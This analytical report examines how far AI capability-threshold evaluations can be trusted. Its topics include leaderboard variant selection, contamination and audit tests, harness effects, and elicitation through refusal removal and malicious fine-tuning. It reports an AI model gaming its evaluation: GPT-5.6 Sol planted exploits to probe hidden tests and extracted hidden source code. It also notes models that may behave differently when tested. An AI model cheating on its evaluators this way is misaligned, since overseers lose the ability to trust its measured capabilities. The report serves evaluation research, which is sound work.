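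Safeguards can affect which model a test measures, even when the weights are identical. Help Net Security explains that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic serves an answer from an older Opus model instead. A biology test run on the customer version of Fable would therefore partly measure Opus.

Meta deliberately entered a special version of Llama 4 Maverick, its spring 2025 model, on LMArena. Visitors to this site, also known as Chatbot Arena, put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Meta's launch text, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, advertised a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". According to The Decoder, that version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Meta released a different version to the public.

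LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the version tested was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. Meta replied that it often tries out several variants. AiNews reports that when LMArena scored the unmodified version, it ranked below older models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

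### The best of many versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private variants from Meta on the Arena in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Another 16 on the site's vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. The Arena let selected developers test variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. The researchers combined records of about two million Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected random match-ups from the site between January and March 2025 and traced the anonymous entries to their makers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

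The scores of Meta's private variants are not public, but we can work out how much luck alone would raise the best score. Suppose a developer tests n equally good versions, and each score contains independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. On average, the best score will exceed the mean by e(n) × σ, where e(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

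We can estimate σ from a test by Singh and colleagues, who entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling the site. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are 95 per cent margins, σ is about 11 points, and two copies of one model would differ by 17 points or more in over a quarter of such trials. The gap was therefore not unusual, but four other models ranked between the two copies.

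| Versions tried | e(n) | Gain on the Arena (σ = 11) | Gain on a 200-question test (σ = 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 2 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 28 points | 9 points |

Picking the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions has an expected gain of about 22 Arena points. Real variants differ in quality, so picking the best of them gains more, and part of that gain reflects a better model. When Singh and colleagues entered two different candidate versions of a larger model, they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Their simulation is less helpful because one passage reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while another reports about 50 points from 20.

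On a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer may prefer the lowest score. Suppose 27 versions would all score 50 per cent on the invented 200-question test from earlier if luck played no part. The lowest would be expected to score about 43 per cent, below the cutoff of 44. Luck is unlikely to make a bigger difference than this, because versions answering the same questions share much of their luck, as the ImageNet models did. On the Arena, by contrast, each entry gets its own questions and voters.

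The developer can correct for this by testing its chosen version again on fresh questions and reporting only the second score. The luck that got the version chosen won't carry over, so the number of versions tried matters much less. Singh and colleagues instead want the Arena to publish every score and to cap private variants at, for example, three at a time. With the cap alone, luck would still add about 9 points to the reported score.

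### What the model practised on

Private testing also gives developers training data. A developer that serves its model through its own interface can collect every question that Arena visitors send to it, and testing more variants yields more questions. Singh and colleagues measured the effect of this data by fine-tuning models on a fixed training budget while varying the share of Arena data. The model trained without Arena data won 23.5 per cent of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style questions. With 70 per cent Arena data it won 49.9 per cent, but the gains on other tasks were limited.

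This is nearly a direct measurement of a test-specific shift. On the Rasch curve described earlier, a rise from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent takes a shift of about 1.2, slightly more than the hypothetical shift of 1 that moved a model across the cutoff. ArenaHard rewards answers that people like, so this kind of practice might raise scores less on a test of laboratory knowledge, but it isn't safe to assume it would have no effect.

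Developers can also train on a test's public items, and sometimes the test's owner discloses this. ARC Prize stated in its original announcement that the o3 preview had trained on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1. The set is meant for training, so this broke no rule, but it makes the score hard to compare with that of a model that hasn't trained on it. System cards are less useful for learning what a model was trained on. Mowshowitz, for example, found no meaningful difference between the training summary for Mythos 5.2 and earlier summaries.

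Practice environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring where a model learns by trial and error, are harder to trace. A developer can build one that closely resembles a test without copying its questions, so a search of the training data for test items would find nothing. Outside evaluators may have to rely on the developer's word. For example, METR based its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on OpenAI's assertions about training pressures and elicitation. When a developer would prefer a low score, what it left out of training also matters.

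### Who knew the cutoff

A developer that published its framework before training ended normally knew the threshold while it was training the model. Anthropic's current policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and The Indian Express reports that training of Model 3, the basis of Mythos 5.2, finished in August or September. Anthropic therefore knew its threshold for AI research during training, but that doesn't show that anyone trained the model with the threshold in mind.

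It would be more informative to know whether the people choosing data, rewards and checkpoints saw the dangerous-capability scores at the time. A developer could withhold those scores from them until training ended and say so in the system card. A policy without a fixed cutoff, like Anthropic's, gives them less to aim at, though Mowshowitz complains that the company never made clear what higher biology result would have triggered its next threshold.

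*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. Barnett and Thiergart argue that without a justification, nobody should draw conclusions about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests. Their non-exhaustive list of assumptions for existing models covers threat modelling, proxy tasks and elicitation. It should also include the assumption that the tested model is the one people will use, which can soon stop being true. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds. A finding that a model lacks a capability could specify the checkpoint it covers and lapse once the developer trains that checkpoint further.

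## Second check: whether a high score still shows the capability

A model can score well because it has the skill, or because it has practised this type of question, seen the test items, or found a way round the scorer. An audit test takes modest effort and separates some of these explanations.

### The audit-test ratio

Someone writes a fresh test, gives it to the same models that took the published one, and compares the gains:

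share of the gain that carries over = gain on the audit test / gain on the published test

An invented example:

| Test | Older model | Newer model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published test | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Audit test | 38 | 58 | 20 |

The ratio is 20/40, so half the gain carries over to the audit test and the other half appears only on the published test. The older model scored 2 points lower on the audit test than on the published one, which suggests the audit test is slightly harder. If so, the newer model's ability corresponds to a score of about 60 on the published test.

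In the earlier example of a safety buffer, the danger level was 70 and the cutoff was 44. Correcting the published score from 80 to 60 brings it below the danger level, but it is still far above the cutoff, so the developer can't rule the ability out. Finding that a score is inflated is therefore not enough on its own to justify dropping the safeguards.

The ratio can mislead if developers also trained the older model against the published test. Its score of 40 is then inflated too, so the gain on the published test looks too small and the ratio comes out too high. The best baseline is a model trained before the test existed.

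A difference in difficulty between the tests can also look like inflation. On the Rasch curve, going from 40 to 80 per cent multiplies the odds of a right answer by six. The same improvement on a much harder audit test would take a model from 10 to 40 per cent. The ratio of the gains would then be 30 points to 40, or 0.75, with no inflation. Matching the difficulty of the tests avoids this error, as does measuring the gains in log-odds, which lowers the ratio in the table above from 0.50 to 0.45.

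Small tests also give imprecise ratios. If both tests have 200 questions and the errors are independent, the 95 per cent interval around 0.5 runs from roughly 0.24 to 0.76. With 1,000 questions each, it narrows to between 0.38 and 0.62. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark papers in which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The method comes from research on schools. American states and districts used test scores to award teacher bonuses and hold schools to account, and critics suspected that teachers were preparing pupils for one particular test. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) examined how far results on such a test generalise to other tests. According to IES's *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2011),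 a grant summary from the US government's education research institute, this line of research has found that score gains can be far larger than the gains in learning they are supposed to signal. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* cites evidence that high stakes can narrow what schools teach.

*Source of Lake Wobegon* calls the school evidence "less than abundant" and objects that the 1991 study was a quasi-experiment in an unidentified district with unidentified tests. The objection is fair, since nobody can check the result, but it matters less for AI, where an auditor can name the models and the published test, and other people can write their own audit test.

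### What a fresh arithmetic test found

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By June 2024 the top models answered more than 95 per cent correctly, and many people suspected that the problems had leaked into the training data. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, and tested the leading models of the day on both sets.

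Much of the team's effort went into making the two sets equally hard. Writers working without language models looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took a given number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers differed. It also discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

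Three checks compared the new problems with the old ones. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new set may have been slightly easier. Two early models, trained only on data from before 2021, did about equally well on both sets.

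The largest drop on the new problems was 8 per cent. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families dropped, while Gemini, GPT and Claude models barely dropped at all. The drops were also small compared with the scores. Phi-2 lost 6 per cent but still solved over half the new problems, so about nine-tenths of its score, counted from zero, carried over.

Memorised test items explain only part of this. Models usually assign a higher probability to text they have seen. When models assigned GSM8K a higher probability, their scores did tend to drop more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, one of the most inflated models, assigned GSM8K a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its reward model had leaked correct chains of reasoning without the problems themselves. The Llemma models showed almost no inflation, even though their developers had found a few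 GSM8K problems in the training data. A search for copied items could therefore have wrongly cleared Math-Shepherd and cast doubt on Llemma, whereas the audit test gave the right result for both.

The strongest models' scores barely dropped, perhaps because their developers cleaned the training data more carefully, or because the models reason well enough to solve new problems even after training on the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of inflation, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

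If they are right, the result is less reassuring for capability thresholds than it first looks. School arithmetic was easy for the frontier models of 2024, so they could solve the problems without the leaked answers. A test for a dangerous capability matters most when the model can only just do the task, and a remembered answer or a familiar format could make much more difference in that case. GSM1k does show that a model can have considerable real skill even when its score is inflated by a few points, so contamination alone doesn't show that a model is incapable.

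### When practice raises both scores

GSM1k copied the style and subject of GSM8K so closely that general practice on school arithmetic would have raised both scores. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes contamination, where the model has seen the test items, from "biased overtraining" on the type of task. An audit test in the same format can't detect biased overtraining. This may not matter for arithmetic, which is learned by practice, but a model that has practised answering multiple-choice questions does better on a multiple-choice biology test without knowing any more biology.

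In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025, first posted July 2024) call this "training on the test task" and don't regard it as cheating. Developers do it when they mix question-and-answer material into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, or when they choose pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores. Because nobody can undo this training, the researchers propose giving every model the same additional training on the task before comparing them.

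They took 56 models of between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and split them into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices. Newer models had often used more computing power, so the researchers fitted a curve that allows for it:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point on the log scale where scores begin to rise above guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. That lead was 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K.

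Next they fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, or on about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models had caught up, often rising sharply from chance level, while the newer ones gained comparatively little.

Two further experiments strongly support the explanation. In the first, the researchers reproduced the newer models' lead by fine-tuning copies of the older models. The copies beat the originals by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, but the difference disappeared when both groups got more of the same training. In the second, the researchers changed only the question format. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC Prize's puzzles, a model's answer is normally the option it rates as the most likely continuation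 of the question. Newer models had no clear lead in that format, but they pulled ahead when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU. Memorised questions can't easily explain this change, because the questions were the same in both formats.

The reverse change removed newer models' lead on MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models scored higher largely because they were better at multiple-choice questions, not necessarily because they knew more. After equal fine-tuning, the apparent progress in accuracy for a given amount of computing power shrank to about a sixth of its original size. Models also moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21. The rebuilt ImageNet test had left rankings almost unchanged, so equal fine-tuning is a much harsher check than new questions in the old format.

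These results don't show that AI had stopped improving, because the comparison holds computing power fixed, and models trained with more of it still scored higher. The largest models tested had 70 billion parameters, and none were frontier models of 2026.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found much the same with models that developers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions of one 7-billion-parameter model led the original by an average of 27 points. That lead almost disappeared after Wang and Heckel briefly trained both the original and the fine-tuned versions with reinforcement learning, first on a single worked example and then on the benchmark's own questions. In the second stage, they rewarded each model for agreeing with its own most common answer, so it never saw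 the correct answers.

When the researchers trained the models on one half of the questions and tested them on the other, the scores were nearly identical, which suggests that the models hadn't overfitted to the questions they had practised on. The method also avoids a weakness of ordinary fine-tuning, where the choice of practice material changed one model's score on a mathematics test by more than 16 per cent. It doesn't remove every difference between models, since the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family kept its lead throughout. That family had learned from the output of a stronger model, and Wang and Heckel think such training can add reasoning ability that equal practice doesn't reproduce.

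But how the gap closed matters for a capability threshold. The newer models kept their high scores, and the older ones rose to match them. If a new model's lead on a biology test disappears after both models get equal practice, the older model most likely already had the ability, and a little fine-tuning brought it out. That is a reason to reassess the older model, but not to exempt the newer one.

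Outsiders will often be unable to run this check because they need suitable practice material and either the model's weights or a developer willing to do the fine-tuning for them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues concede that such material may be expensive or unavailable, and that it would be hard to correct for practice on a developer's private data. A good practice set for weapons tasks would also be dangerous in itself.

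### Four benchmarks in 2026

By 2026, a jump on a well-known benchmark could have several causes at once. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts, describes three ways test information leaks to a model: training data drawn from the same source as the test, near-duplicates of test items that a text search misses, and repeated queries to the evaluator. Faulty test items can also make a score wrong, as can the harness, the software that presents the task and gives the model its tools.

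SWE-bench Verified had most of these problems. It consists of 500 real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects, and a model passes if its change to the code satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and withdrew its support in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026). Scores on it had been standard in announcements of new models, and OpenAI notes that tracking progress on such tasks is an important part of its Preparedness Framework.

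The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining tasks were too hard or broken. It audited the 27.6 per cent of tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of those, or about 82 of the 500 tasks, had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6 per cent, less than three points above the best score.

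OpenAI also concluded that contamination was growing. Leaked solutions raise scores, whereas bad tests lower the score of a model that hasn't seen the solutions. The two faults may also combine, because a flawed test often accepts only one particular fix, which a model can supply if it saw that fix in training. A score well above the ceiling would then be a bad sign, since a model could reach it only through luck or prior exposure to the solutions.

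Scaffold changes also complicate comparisons over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which reports results on only 484 of the 500 tasks, labels the benchmark "Flawed" and warns that Epoch substantially upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. Part of any rise on its chart across that month could come from that upgrade. Models surely got better at programming in this period, but the last few points on SWE-bench Verified are poor evidence of it.

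OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, as the successor. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July, OpenAI described a similar audit of this benchmark, in which an automated pipeline searched the models' attempts, their failure records and the details of each task for likely flaws in the tests.

Overly strict tests can't have produced the 57-point rise, because they hold scores down by rejecting good work. They could explain at most the best model's remaining failures, about 20 per cent of tasks. Leaked solutions, practice on similar tasks, tests that accept bad work and real progress could all have contributed to the rise. SWE-bench Pro draws on both public and private code repositories, so it has something close to a built-in audit test. If scores on the private tasks had risen by a similar amount,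 leaked solutions would be an unlikely explanation.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, had errors on a larger scale. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all the problems and left 43 in the hardest tier, which had started with 50. When that tier launched in July 2025, the best score on it was about 5 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected problems, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

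The corrections can't explain a change of that size. Even if 42 per cent of the original 50 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5 per cent on the whole set would have been just under 9 per cent on the sound ones. The rise from 9 to 97.6 is almost as large as the rise from 5. Unless solutions leaked, most of the gain looks like real progress on problems of this kind. This case qualifies the SWE-bench one, because a large share of bad items doesn't necessarily mean that a large share of the gain is false.

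ARC Prize's results for Astra almost completely isolate the effect of the harness. In September 2026 the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's newest set of interactive puzzles, with the standard harness, and 99.9 per cent with one that let the model use OpenAI's own features for managing its working context. Both scores date from the same day, so neither further training nor new leaks can explain the 37-point gap.

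ARC Prize treats 62.7 as the fair figure for comparing developers, because every model gets the same software. Someone applying a capability threshold should use 99.9, since OpenAI's customers and staff can use OpenAI's features. If the cutoff were 80 per cent, whether the model reached it would depend on the harness, so a cutoff needs to specify the harness as well as the score.

### When the model cheats on the scorer

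Fresh questions don't help if the model has learned to exploit the scoring. A model that can extract the hidden answers from one test can probably extract them from a new test that runs on the same software. Its score gain then carries over in full, and the audit-test ratio is near 1 even though the model hasn't solved any of the questions.

In June 2026, METR found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on the tasks it uses to measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than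 for any other public model it had run on the same type of harness.

The estimate depends almost entirely on how the evaluator counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

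To see how the spread arises, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30 per cent if the cheats count as failures, 60 per cent (three out of five) if they are discarded, and 80 per cent if they count as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50 per cent, so it is shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

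Each rule assumes something about what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. Counting cheats as failures assumes it would have failed every time, which is probably too harsh. Counting them as successes assumes it could have done all the work honestly, and there is little reason to believe that. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

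METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. That seems right, and it makes headlines about either end of the range hard to defend. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which suggested a model not far beyond the state of the art. Inflated scores are less of a worry for this conclusion than usual, because they would have made the model look more capable than it was. The reliance on OpenAI is a separate weakness. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement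 and OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

Evaluators would get a better measurement by closing the loopholes and running the tasks again. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so evaluators could vary the wording and see whether the model cheats less. BAITBENCH plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, so its designers know in advance where an agent might cheat.

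Whether cheating should count against a capability depends on the threshold. When a model extracts hidden source code, evaluators learn little about its ability to do honest engineering, but the extraction is directly relevant to a cybersecurity threshold. An evaluator who only marks the attempt as a failure could miss that evidence.

### What an inflated score costs

False alarms from inflated scores harm users as well as the developer. A biologist with a legitimate question, for example, may get a refusal or an answer from a weaker model.

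Developers often accept this risk knowingly. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, which it had not done for any earlier launch. To see why, suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected would cause losses 50 times the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are then worth paying for whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2 per cent. If an audit test cut that chance from 60 to 20 per cent, it would reveal a lot of inflation in the score, but the safeguards would still be justified.

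An announcement that a model has reached the threshold used to suggest that somebody had shown the capability, but with this precaution it may now mean only that nobody could rule the capability out. Anyone counting these announcements to measure how fast dangerous capabilities are arriving will overestimate the pace unless they separate the two kinds. Developers could avoid the confusion by stating which kind they are declaring and publishing any audit result.

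A developer whose model has just scored above a cutoff can also argue that contamination, faulty items or a generous harness inflated the score, and sometimes it will be right. But it has an interest in finding these faults in high scores and much less interest in finding them in low ones. The audit test should therefore come from someone other than the developer, the rule for interpreting its results should be fixed beforehand, and the safeguards should stay in place until the results are in.

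## Third check: whether a low score still shows its absence

When a model fails a test, the result shows only that it failed with those prompts, those tools and that much time. Someone else may later get it to succeed. To rule a capability out, a developer has to argue that nobody in a position to do harm would succeed by any method within their means. This is harder than showing that the model has the capability, which takes only one success, and a developer must rule the capability out to release the model without extra safeguards.

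A model can score low even though it has the ability, or is close to having it. The model may refuse to answer, or the testers may have given it poor prompts and too little time. The developer may have left the relevant material out of training, so that the model needs only a little more training to gain the ability, or may have trained it to suppress knowledge it still has. The model may also act differently because it detects that it is being tested.

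In an invented example, experts put the chance that a model is dangerous at 40 per cent before testing, and 90 per cent of harmless models and 10 per cent of dangerous ones score below the cutoff. A low score then reduces the chance of danger to about 7 per cent (0.04 / 0.58). If poor elicitation lets half of the dangerous models score low, a low score reduces it only to 27 per cent. In the earlier cost example, safeguards were worth paying for whenever the chance of danger exceeded 2 per cent. A low score here brings the chance below that only if the test misses fewer than about 3 per cent of dangerous models. Developers can hardly measure that miss rate, because they have few known dangerous models to test.

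### Bringing the ability out

Testers start by removing refusals. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, scored 0 on long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) removed the refusals with further reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model did as well as before on general science questions. After further training in biology, it scored higher on the questions it had refused than human experts, who got about 20 per cent.

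A low score may also reflect a lack of tools or time. According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the model's improvement in biology came from the loss of refusals and from a web browser. Extra time can be easy to add. On ExploitBench, a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an automatic message that told the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. The message raised its average from 9.62 to 10.14 of the test's 16 stages. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed Opus 5 100 million tokens, or fragments of text, for each attempt on its simulated networks, and still thought a higher limit would probably improve the results.

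Testers can also give the model repeated attempts. If it succeeds in 5 per cent of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 40 per cent for 10 attempts and 92 per cent for 50. This helps only a user who can recognise a success. A hacker knows when an exploit has worked, but a novice with ten different answers about a laboratory procedure doesn't know which one to trust. Wallace and colleagues tried taking the most common answer on a multiple-choice biology test, but it didn't improve the score. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. They thought a well-funded group might manage that many in a private copy of the target's software, but that the number would deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

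The last step is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous domain, which costs the most and needs expert data. Testers can always think of one more method, so when they rule out a capability, they should state the budget and skill level of the attacker they assume. Otherwise readers can't judge whether the testers tried hard enough.

Anthropic's biology assessment of Opus 5 shows how weak elicitation can affect a decision to rule out a capability, even when the model scores high. On automated tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had placed below its threshold for novel weapons, and slightly better on some of them. Anthropic nevertheless judged Opus 5 weaker in biology, based on additional evidence. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's explanation was that the model checked its own work unproductively and tended to over-engineer. He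 isn't persuaded, because better instructions could fix both problems, and no sensible user would let the model sit idle for eight hours in a 24-hour study costing $10,000. His objection seems right about the ranking of the two models, but it doesn't show that Opus 5 reached the threshold, since Mythos 5 was below it too.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them or stop other people from training the model further. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, in-domain data and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

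For biology, they continued the model's reinforcement learning with a web browser, using public and internal question sets. The model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they created extra practice material for that task. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

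The tuned model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed-weight model o3 on a test of practical biology knowledge, but lower on the other internal biology tests. The tuned model also did worse than experts at debugging protocols. On four more tests, run with help from the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. In cybersecurity, the extra training raised the professional-level score slightly, within the margin of error. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed a simulated network without hints.

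OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the tuned model did not reach High in either field.

A low score from the tuned model is much better evidence that the capability is absent than a low score from the released version. Practice on biology questions may have inflated the tuned model's scores, but overstating a model's capability is the safer error when trying to rule that capability out. The comparison with o3 was also conservative, because only gpt-oss received the special training.

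The argument is weaker on whether o3 itself was below the High threshold. In biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals, but they didn't fine-tune it for the domain. If OpenAI underestimated o3, its finding on gpt-oss has the same error. OpenAI was by then treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so o3 may not have been far below the threshold. Some of the tests were also small. One had 52 questions, and its cutoff was the 80th-percentile expert's score. For a model that gets half the answers right, the margin of error on that test is about 14 percentage points either way.

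Wallace and colleagues list other reasons they might not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not add back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. They also warn against judging each open model only by how much it adds to the last one, because a series of small increases could take open models past the High threshold.

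The fine-tuning did little to improve the model's cybersecurity performance because most of its failures were general. The model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. It chose not to browse the web 74 per cent of the time. A low score caused by such failures is unlikely to rule out the capability for long, since developers have commercial reasons to fix them.

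The results bear on a dispute about whether OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 weakened the duty to test fine-tuned models. The framework calls for fine-tuning only when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. One argument for that limit is that customers of a closed model can't retrain it as they please, and OpenAI's safeguards stay in place. But somebody who steals the weights can retrain the model, and theft is the reason the framework demands stronger security at High. If OpenAI uses a test that ignores retraining to decide whether a model needs that security, it may fail to protect a model that needs it.

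The gpt-oss results suggest that a narrower duty would have missed little. Most of the gain in biology came from steps that OpenAI also takes with closed models, and the gain in cybersecurity was negligible. But gpt-oss is only one model, and OpenAI had already given it extensive general training. Fine-tuning should reveal more when the developer has deliberately left a subject out of training.

### The cyber training that Anthropic left out

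Anthropic states in the Claude Opus 5 system card, dated 24 July 2026, that it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and it attributes the model's cyber skill to general improvement. According to Quartz (2026), the company had taken the same approach with Opus 4.8. With the earlier Opus 4.7 it went further and, according to ITPro, actively tried to reduce the model's cybersecurity performance during training.

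Anthropic tested Opus 5 with its safeguards switched off and compared it with Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. The last column below shows Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 as a fraction of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
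| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox 147: attempts with a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

In OSS-Fuzz, a model searches open-source software for unknown flaws, and in the Firefox test it tries to turn known crashes into attacks. CyScenarioBench simulates multi-stage operations. Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws and clearly worse at exploiting them. Even without deliberate cyber training, Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 on most of these tests.

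AISI found a smaller difference when it tested early checkpoints of Opus 5 on simulated networks. The model fully took over a simulated company network in 8 of 10 attempts, about as often as Mythos 5. On a better-defended network, its best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but on average it got less far than the Mythos models. AISI judged that Opus 5 and the two Mythos models it had tested were similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected networks once inside. Mowshowitz doubts that Opus 5 is as capable at this as the Mythos models, but he can see how AISI's tests led it to that conclusion.

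The size of the gap also depends on the time allowed. On ExploitGym, another test of turning known flaws into attacks, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours but fell behind when both had six. An evaluator who allowed only two hours might conclude that the missing training had made almost no difference.

We also can't attribute the whole gap to the missing training. Mowshowitz suspects that model size also matters, with larger models gaining most on the hardest tasks. To separate the two causes, Anthropic would have to train a copy of Opus 5 on cyber tasks and change nothing else.

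Anthropic didn't treat the lower scores as fully ruling out the capability. It gave Opus 5 cyber safeguards much like those of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, but let all users search source code for flaws. Mowshowitz reports Anthropic's claim that the safeguards would interrupt users 85 per cent less often than Fable's. So the omission gave customers some freedom, and misjudging the gap would have done less harm than if Anthropic had dropped the safeguards.

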